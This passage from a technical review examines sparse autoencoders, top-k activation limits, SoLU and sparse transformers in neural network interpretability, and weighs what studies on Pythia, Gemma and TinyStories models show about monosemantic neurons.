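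These results are evidence against pushing neurons to represent whole classes. Elite BackProp improved accuracy even though it ties filters to classes, but the gain may come from sparsity in general. A filter can belong to the elites of several classes, and most of the other sparsity methods in that comparison also improved accuracy.

The results are much weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons. A neuron that responds only to wheels is monosemantic, but it is active for cars, lorries and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low. Penalising selectivity could even lead a network to learn such neurons. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in networks that classify scenes than in networks that classify objects. They suggest this is because one scene contains many objects. A lamp detector, for example, helps to recognise bedrooms, living rooms and offices without being selective for any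 of them.

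## Sparse autoencoders: a limit applied to a trained network's activations

A sparse autoencoder leaves the network unchanged, whereas Sparling and Elite BackProp change how it trains. Researchers record the activations of one layer of a trained network, then train an autoencoder much wider than that layer to reconstruct them with few active neurons. If the layer stores many factors as overlapping directions, each autoencoder neuron should ideally respond to one factor.

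Without a limit on active neurons, the autoencoder could reconstruct the original activations perfectly without disentangling them. For example, if the original layer has 512 neurons and the autoencoder has 1,024, the autoencoder could use one neuron for the positive values of each original neuron and another for the negative values. If only 30 neurons may be active at a time, it has to find patterns that each account for a large part of the activations whenever they occur.

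### Early gains over the original neurons

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on small Pythia models. In their main comparison, each autoencoder was twice as wide as the layer it was trained on. The autoencoders' neurons had much higher auto-interpretation scores than the original neurons, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4, independent component analysis, an older method for finding statistically independent directions, did about as well as the autoencoder, and in the final layer the autoencoder brought little improvement.

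The original neurons were a weak baseline, because these autoencoders were applied to the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a language model adds its results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect single neurons to match factors there.

In another experiment, which is more informative about sparsity, the model had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. Cunningham and colleagues took activations from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and copied them into the original sentence, a few autoencoder neurons at a time. They needed fewer of these neurons than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. An autoencoder trained without the penalty did not have this advantage. With a stronger penalty, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately,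 and the predictions stayed further from those for the Vanessa sentence.

Gao and colleagues scaled their top-k autoencoders up to 16 million neurons, trained on GPT-4's activations. They varied both width and k, and found that the reconstruction error fell predictably as either increased. Researchers can't identify the right k from an error that keeps falling, so many have treated k as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

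### When an autoencoder can recover the true factors

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* asks when the neurons would match the true factors exactly. Its model assumes that a layer's activations are a linear mixture of sparse factors, $h=Wx$. The autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no biases. If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, one of the best possible autoencoders computes

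$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x).$$

Even this autoencoder can get the factors wrong. In one example, the first of three factors has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. Factor values of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) become activations of (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second factor, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. In another example, the three factors' directions form a triangle in two dimensions, and values of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) become (0.3, 0, 0).

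In both examples, the code is exact when only one factor is present, as it was for Elhage and colleagues' opposite pair. The paper proves that recovery becomes complete as the factors become extremely rare. If the autoencoder also has exactly as many neurons as there are factors, this solution is the only optimum.

In both examples the information is already missing from the layer. Adding the same amount to all three factors of the triangle leaves $h$ unchanged, so no method could recover their values from $h$ alone. Larger layers are less restrictive. By the counting argument of Klindt and colleagues, a layer of 100 neurons can represent up to 50 factors at a time without ambiguity, if their directions are suitable. The paper's theorems, which concern a restricted kind of autoencoder, therefore do not establish its conclusion that full disentangling is mathematically impossible at realistic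 sparsity.

As a remedy, the paper proposes giving more weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that seem more monosemantic, using their variance as a guide. This raised auto-interpretation scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that autoencoders can recover factors when many are present at once, and measure how often they fail. They placed 3,200 factors in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each factor was present in one input in 160, so an average input contained 20. They gave every autoencoder the correct width of 3,200 and the correct active count of 20, then counted a factor as recovered if a neuron's decoder pattern matched its direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

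The top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the factors. The batch version of top-k recovered three out of 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller autoencoders inside larger ones, and JumpReLU autoencoders also recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the active neurons for every input leaves training less room to find another code that reconstructs well.

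When some factors were much more common than others, as in real data, top-k recovered 43% of the factors and the other three methods recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the factors they found were among the most common. Missing a rare factor adds almost nothing to the average error.

### Choosing k

These autoencoders had the right k, which nobody knows for a real network. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) examined what happens when k is wrong. They began with five factors at right angles to one another, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of 2 were active and the correct k was 2. The first factor tended to occur together with each of the other four. They trained autoencoders with the batch rule, which allows the average k to be a fraction. With k = 2, every neuron matched one factor. With k = 1.8, the neurons for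 the other four factors all mixed in a positive component of the first factor, even though training had started from the correct solution. When they made the correlations negative, the component was negative instead.

Negative mixing could affect many neurons, because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a neuron for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

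A small calculation shows why training leaves the correct solution. Suppose two factors have the value 1 when present and directions at right angles, and that only one neuron may be active. The second factor occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the first on 10%. With one clean neuron per factor, the autoencoder loses one factor whenever both are present, which gives an average error of 0.1. Now tilt the second neuron's pattern towards the first factor by an angle $\theta$. The error becomes

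$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the new error when the second factor occurs alone, and the second term is the reduced error when both occur. For small angles, the gain grows in proportion to the angle and the loss only with its square, so a slight tilt always helps. The best angle is about 17 degrees, where the error is 0.07. This simple case leaves out the constant that a decoder adds to every reconstruction. That constant can compensate for much of what factors share by chance, which may be why uncorrelated factors did not mix in the experiment.

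The same happened with 50 correlated factors in 100 dimensions, of which an average of 11 were present:

| Active count of the autoencoder | What the neurons represented |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every neuron mixed factors, and those for common factors suffered most |
| 11 | Each neuron matched one factor |
| 18 | Many neurons were correct, but others mixed factors |

At an active count (k) of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true factors had 4.88. Comparing the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore lead someone to reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when k is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting point.

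Autoencoders trained with k decreasing from 20 to the correct value of 11 learned the right factors, while those trained with k increasing from 2 to 11 still had many wrong neurons at the end. This is another reason, besides keeping neurons alive, to start with a loose limit and tighten it.

To look for a suitable k without knowing the factors, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the $n$ neurons' decoder patterns $d_i$ overlap on average:

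$$c=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

If many neurons contain some of the same factors, their patterns point in more similar directions and $c$ rises. In the experiment with 50 factors, $c$ was lowest at the correct count of 11 active neurons. For autoencoders with 32,768 neurons on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, $c$ rose sharply once k, the number of active neurons, fell below about 200. Classifiers using small sets of these neurons also performed best on more than 100 tasks when k was near 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have fewer than 100 active neurons, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

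The measure is better at ruling out a very low k than at finding the best one. On Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was not at the k that gave the best classification. There may also be no single correct k. On another layer of Gemma, the neurons' patterns suggested that some neurons were cleaner at k = 750 than at k = 200, while others were more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders performed better when many neurons were active, possibly because each neuron has its own threshold.

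### General features absorbed by specific ones

A cap can also cause errors when one factor implies another. Every dog is an animal, so an input about dogs contains both factors. Suppose 20% of inputs are about animals, and a quarter of those are about dogs. With one neuron per factor, an average of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 neurons are active per input. But the autoencoder can add the animal direction to the dog neuron's pattern and leave the animal neuron inactive on dogs. Each animal input then needs only one active neuron, and the average falls to 0.20 with no loss in reconstruction. Pressure towards fewer active neurons therefore favours this arrangement.

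Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the specific neuron absorbs part of the general feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a way for autoencoders to improve their sparsity by mixing hierarchical features. The dog neuron is still easy to describe, but the animal neuron now has an exception that a reader would not see in its strongest examples.

The exception for dogs might barely lower the neuron's auto-interpretation score. In a detection test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages, about six of the inactive ones would be about dogs. A judge given the description "animals" would misclassify those six, lowering the score by only three percentage points. But someone using the neuron to find every passage about animals would miss a quarter of them.

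### Cutting k from 500 to 50

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, lowered k during training and reported a collapse in interpretability. They used dSprites and Shapes3D, and combined a variational autoencoder with ten latent variables and an 8,192-neuron sparse autoencoder on one of its earlier layers, which had 4,096 neurons.

The variational autoencoder first trained alone for 30 passes through the data. The sparse autoencoder then trained for ten passes with k = 500, and finally both trained together for 50 passes. During joint training, k stayed at 500 for five passes, fell along a smooth curve to 50 over the next 40, and stayed there for the last five. In a second version, an L1 penalty of increasing strength replaced the top-k rule.

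Roy and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it was active on fewer than one image in 1,000. They called it specialised if its mutual information with at least one factor exceeded 0.5. At k = 500, 1.2% of the neurons were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. The results at the end, averaged over three runs with standard deviations for the MIG, were:

| Dataset and method | Dead neurons | Specialised neurons | MIG |
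|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, top-k with k = 50 | 34.4% | 1,188 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| dSprites, L1 | 41.7% | 479 | 0.23 ± 0.25 |
| Shapes3D, top-k with k = 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, L1 | 90.6% | 86 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |

Another 100 passes at k = 50 revived almost none of the dead neurons, whose share went from 34.4% to 34.7% on dSprites and from 62.7% to 59.8% on Shapes3D. The number of specialised neurons fell by 54% on dSprites but rose by 82% on Shapes3D. The reconstruction error of the images stayed stable as k fell. Roy and colleagues conclude that strong sparsity inevitably destroys interpretable neurons and that the MIG does not reflect this loss.

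The data do not support that conclusion well. For dSprites, the paper gives two different counts of specialised neurons at k = 50. One table has 1,188, while another has 328 and lists 1,188 as the count at k = 500. The 328 is probably a mistake, since it matches the Shapes3D entry, including the margin of error. The extended runs also start from 1,188. A later table has 555, which fits a 54% fall from 1,188 but not from 328. If 1,188 is the count at k = 50, the paper has no count for dSprites at k = 500, and the reported decline on that dataset has no basis.

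On Shapes3D, the number of specialised neurons fell from 905 at k = 500 to 328 at k = 50. Dead neurons have no effect on the code, though, so they shouldn't be counted as uninterpretable. Among the neurons still in use, the specialised share was about 11.6% at k = 500 and 10.7% at k = 50. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from neurons dying, with little sign that the remaining ones had become more mixed. On dSprites, which has five factors, more than 5,000 neurons were still in use.

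The definition of a specialised neuron also suits a sparse layer poorly. At k = 50, the average neuron is active on 0.6% of images, so whether it is active carries about 0.05 bits of information. Even if its activation had 20 distinguishable strengths, the total would be 0.08 bits. Such a neuron can't reach a threshold of 0.5 bits, however clearly it marks one property. The definition also counts a neuron as specialised when it is highly informative about two factors.

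Roy and colleagues computed the MIG on the ten latent variables of the variational autoencoder, but the cap applied to the sparse autoencoder on the earlier layer. They attached a second sparse autoencoder to the ten latent variables, but it had only 20 neurons, so a limit of 50 could not restrict it. A stable MIG is therefore not evidence that disentanglement survived in the capped layer, or that the MIG fails to detect damage there. The paper also gives no MIG values for k = 500 for comparison, and the final scores vary widely between runs.

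The experiment provides evidence that lowering the active count can sharply reduce the number of neurons ever used, but this effect may depend on the training method. One of the two revival measures gave new weights to neurons only when more than half were dead, and the dSprites runs ended well below that level. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of their experiment gave different rates of dead neurons because its revival methods were weaker. They did not test an auxiliary loss like that of Gao and colleagues.

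### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

For language models, most evidence that sparse autoencoders separate meaningful factors comes from auto-interpretation scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the scores depend on what the language model has learned. They trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The autoencoders had k = 32 and 64 times as many neurons as the layers they described. For each Pythia model, the comparison included five versions:

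- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings at the input;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each autoencoder and scored their descriptions with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

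The likely explanation is that text itself is sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" occurs rarely, and it enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, except in the control. If a layer's input is a sparse mixture of factors, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by random weights $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a mixture of the same sparse factors in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in small artificial examples that random networks can make their input look sparser than it was, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

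The neurons did differ between random and trained networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each neuron's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In random networks, neurons at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

A neuron that is active on a single word is monosemantic whether or not the network has been trained, so the high scores are correct. They show that the autoencoder has separated properties of the text, but not that the language model learned or uses those properties. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what trained models have learned.

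### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the trained language model but preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each neuron is active, and its decoder determines which pattern the neuron adds to the reconstruction. One baseline had a frozen random decoder, and another had a frozen random encoder. In a third, the decoder could learn, but every neuron's pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

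For the batch top-k rule with an average of 160 active neurons out of 73,728, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification with one neuron | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

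The classification test picks the neuron that best distinguishes examples of a concept, such as positive reviews or a programming language, and measures how accurately it identifies them. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test copies the activations of selected neurons from one word to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still have its inhabitants speak French. On auto-interpretation, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with the restricted decoder scored 0.88.

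Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. This is convincing for classification, because with tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test also trains its own selection of neurons, so it can use neurons that aren't individually meaningful.

But the baselines are less random than they may seem. A pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted pattern has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but it can learn to overlap strongly with one. Tightening the restriction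 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the classification score to 0.64. Even then, a pattern can reach a similarity of 0.31 to a feature.

The auto-interpretation result needs a similar qualification, because the score depends on when a neuron is active. The encoder determines this, and it could still learn when the decoder was restricted. Only freezing the encoder tests whether random activation patterns look meaningful. About 30% of the neurons then scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect, but the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

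The paper's main comparison also uses the best baseline for each test, a random decoder for classification and a restricted one for editing. Across three layers of two language models, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per test between fully trained autoencoders and baselines. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. These results come from only three runs of each autoencoder. On two of the three layers, the editing scores were close, with trained autoencoders between 0.51 and 0.53 and most baselines at about 0.49.

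Top-k recovered the artificial factors almost perfectly but had no clear advantage on Gemma, where its baselines again came close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute the recovery to the simplified data. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and recommend that researchers train the same baselines alongside any new autoencoder and report the difference for each test. That difference varies with the test. On Gemma's middle layer, the trained autoencoder led the best baseline by 0.03 when one neuron identified each concept and by 0.05 when five did so together.

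## Language models trained with few active neurons

When a sparse autoencoder has no neuron for some property, researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder missed the property or the language model never represented it. Takahashi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of active neurons in the language model itself, so researchers interpret the same neurons the model computes with. However, this limit may make the model worse at predicting text.

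Most language models are transformers, in which two kinds of block add their results to each token's residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP blocks process each token separately. They expand the residual stream into a wider hidden layer, apply a function such as the ReLU, and compress the result back to the stream's width. A limit on active neurons can apply to the hidden layers of the MLP blocks or to the residual stream.

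### Competition without a fixed limit

An early attempt by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function in the MLP blocks. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by a share that depends on all the others:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i=z_i\cdot\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The shares add up to 1, so the neurons compete for them. In a layer of four neurons, the results are:

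| Pre-activations | Shares | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

With SoLU, a strong neuron passes on nearly its full value and suppresses the weaker ones, while a signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favours representing a factor with a single neuron. But the suppressed activations are small rather than zero, so SoLU doesn't limit the number of active neurons.

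A model with SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Models with both performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

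Three of the paper's authors rated neurons from SoLU and ordinary models without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each kind of model at each of five model sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were rated interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may come from the normalisation.

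The normalisation also weakens the competition. Pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) give SoLU activations of about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), and pre-activations of (1, 1, 0, 0) give only about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). After normalisation, the two become

$$(1.73,\,-0.58,\,-0.58,\,-0.58)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1),$$

which have the same sum of squares. The signal that SoLU had suppressed for using two neurons therefore reaches the next layer at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models used this route to carry factors that don't match single neurons. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. This check was informal and not blinded. The raters had looked only at activations from before the normalisation, where such mixed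 signals are easy to miss.

Elhage and colleagues later warned that their ratings are a poor guide for designing monosemantic models, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when weakly active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes more broadly that a local constraint may leave a network's incentive to compress information intact, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

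In the SoLU models, what a neuron responds to can also depend on the model's width. One neuron in a small model responded to hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. In a larger model, separate neurons responded to single hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder split apostrophes among several neurons.

### A top-k rule on the residual stream

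Takahashi and colleagues set an exact limit on the number of active neurons, and applied it to the residual stream instead of the MLP blocks. They trained transformers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The models had 8, 16 or 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. At the end of each layer except the last two, a top-k rule kept 64 neurons active per token, which is 6% of the narrower stream and 3% of the wider one. The rule took full effect only after the first fifth of training.

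The dense layers at the end improve predictions considerably. Takahashi and colleagues measured this by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. In an 8-layer model with 1,024 neurons, perplexity was 19.4 with no dense layers, 17.1 with one and 16.1 with two. However, the neurons in these layers are no more constrained than those in an ordinary model.

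In an ordinary transformer, individual neurons in the residual stream have no special status because the blocks can read and write along any direction. A top-k rule changes this because rotating the latent space would change which values survive. The same neuron can also keep its meaning from layer to layer. Takahashi and colleagues tracked a neuron that responds to the word "work". It responded selectively only in the lower layers during the first 1,000 training steps, but later did so in nearly all layers.

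To measure how specialised the neurons are, they computed each neuron's token entropy,

$$H=-\sum_d p_d\log p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on token $d$ of the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, activation spread evenly over 1,000 tokens gives an entropy of 6.9, and over 10,000 tokens 9.2. In an ordinary 24-layer model, the average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, dropped sharply between layers 5 and 7, and then climbed back to between 8 and 9. In the top-k models it stayed between 6 and 7 until the two dense layers, where it jumped. The wider model had the lower entropy.

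Some of this difference follows from the limit on active neurons. If only 64 of 2,048 neurons can be active on a token, an average neuron is active on about 3% of tokens, and usually on fewer different ones. Low token entropy also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron that responds only to the unrelated words "tax" and "cat" would have very low entropy too.

A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to address this. It takes the tokens that strongly activate a neuron, calculates how similar each pair is in meaning, and measures how widely these similarities vary. Top-k models had values of 3.0 to 3.7, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for ordinary ones. But unrelated tokens would also get a low value if their similarities were all about equally low, so this measure also can't confirm that a neuron's tokens are related.

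Steering experiments provide more direct evidence. Takahashi and colleagues chose neurons with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one neuron's pre-activation at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Increasing the "work" neuron in layer 22 produced a story about a power plant and a challenging project. Increasing a science neuron produced a story about scientists, and increasing a numbers neuron produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. These neurons clearly influence what the model writes, but the examples are hand-picked, and there is no matching test of neurons from an ordinary model.

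### What the residual-stream limit costs

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rule does not materially harm performance. Their own results contradict this. The table compares their largest top-k model with two ordinary models of the same width, 2,048 neurons:

| Test | Ordinary, 24 layers | Top-k, 24 layers | Ordinary, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.22 |
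| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 11.73 | 21.98 | 15.04 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 64.06% | 32.62% | 58.08% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 37.49% | 27.90% | 32.76% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.81% | 35.11% | 31.88% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.20% | 52.33% | 51.14% |

On ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, the top-k model lost most of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. On HellaSwag, it also fell close to the chance score of 25%. On WinoGrande, which offers two choices, even the ordinary model scored barely above the chance score of 50%, so there was little room for a drop. On four of the six tests, the top-k model did worse than an ordinary model with a third as many layers.

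Widening the residual stream lowered the perplexity but helped much less on science questions. An 8-layer top-k model with 2,048 neurons had a perplexity of 12.3, better than the 14.7 of an ordinary 8-layer model with 1,024. But it answered only 34% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. Even with 8,192 neurons, the top-k model reached just 39%.

Increasing k did not close the gap in perplexity with the ordinary model either. In the 8-layer model with 1,024 neurons, perplexity was 18.8 at k = 8, 16.1 at k = 64 and 15.8 at k = 512, compared with 14.7 for the ordinary model. Most of the gap at k = 64 therefore remained even when half of the neurons could be active. This may be because the limit applies to the residual stream, so whatever it removes is unavailable to all later layers, whereas a limit inside an MLP block affects only what that block adds.

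### Thirty-five small transformers

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, put the top-k rule inside the MLP blocks. Each block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big),$$

so its output is a weighted sum of at most k columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron. The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 neurons. They learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

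The experiment varied the width of the hidden layers and the number of active neurons, k, separately. The hidden layers were $M$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer. For each width, k was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every 1,000 steps, the training program gave new random weights to any neuron active on fewer than five tokens in a million, to keep neurons from dying. Even so, 22.9% of the neurons were dead in the widest model with k = 8.

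Loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell as either quantity increased. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L(M,k)=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,k^{-0.015},$$

which accounts for 94% of the variation in loss among the 35 models. According to the formula, lowering k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by 3.2%, and doubling the width reduces it by 2.6%. A layer 2.3 times as wide would therefore make up for the lower k. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign that highly sparse, interpretable transformers may not have to sacrifice performance.

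That figure compares two sparse models, and the comparison with a dense model is less favourable. With k = 8, the main model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to reach about the same loss as a dense model with 1,024, an eightfold increase in width. The formula is also unreliable for much larger models, because it predicts that loss approaches zero as the width grows, while real text always remains partly unpredictable.

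### Scores at equal loss and equal width

Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with 8,192 neurons and k = 8 for their other experiments because only 3.5% of its neurons were dead. To compute the auto-interpretation score, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated it most strongly. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

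| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The last two rows are unusually good evidence that limiting the number of active neurons helps, because these models share their width, training data and random seed. Widening the dense model from 256 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by 0.10, and limiting the number of active neurons then raised it by another 0.20. The sparse model is still easier to interpret when the models are compared at equal loss, so its advantage isn't merely a result of predicting text less well.

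The score can be high for networks that have learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues report no score for an untrained sparse transformer. They also picked the active test examples in proportion to how strongly each one activated the neuron, so weak activations had little influence on the score.

Even in this model, a neuron's label can fit its strong activations much better than its weak ones. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific, recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises, being tired from an activity, or the lesson at the end of a story. One neuron in the fourth layer responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a surprising object appears, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At half its maximum activation, it responds to a nearby word in similar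 sentences. At a tenth, its examples include the "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away", which has nothing to do with a surprising object.

### Twelve neurons for one word

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could produce it alone. They judged each set by two ratios:

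- *Faithfulness* is the probability of the word when all MLP neurons outside the circuit are switched off, divided by its normal probability. It should be close to 1.
- *Completeness* is the probability when only the circuit's neurons are switched off, divided by the normal probability. It should be close to 0.

Eleven neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, and switching them off reduced the probability of "eat" to a fifth. In the first layer, some of them respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and a named character, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, especially "eat". When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

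They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Of all 16, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. The results varied widely:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Probability left when they are off, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |
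| paper | More than 50 | Not measured |

For "mirror", three neurons can produce the word, but they are hardly necessary because other neurons can produce it too. A small faithful circuit can therefore be only one of several ways the model can make the same prediction. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. The attention blocks keep working during these tests, so the circuits don't show how information about Jack's hunger gets from one word to another.

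Korznikov and colleagues do not report running the same search on their dense models, so it is unclear whether the limit on active neurons made the circuits small.

### Testing autoencoders on known neurons

The sparse model also allows a test of sparse autoencoders on language with a known answer. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known patterns, exactly the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the outputs of the middle layer, with the correct width of 8,192 and the correct k of 8. They compared it with a *transcoder*, which has the same structure but receives the block's input and has to predict its output. For each of the model's neurons, they took the learned pattern with the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's output pattern, and averaged these similarities:

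| Rule used in training | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 8 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Top-k, k = 16 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Batch top-k, average of 8 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

These are averages over three training runs, which hardly differed. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24. The sparse autoencoder did better than that but was far from recovering the neurons.

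This result is disappointing for sparse autoencoders. Part of the reason may be that a language model's neurons differ greatly in how often they are active. On artificial data, a top-k autoencoder with the correct settings had recovered almost all the factors when they were equally common, but fewer than half when some were much rarer. A lack of information in the layer is a less likely explanation, since 256 dimensions are ample for eight active patterns if the patterns are in general position.

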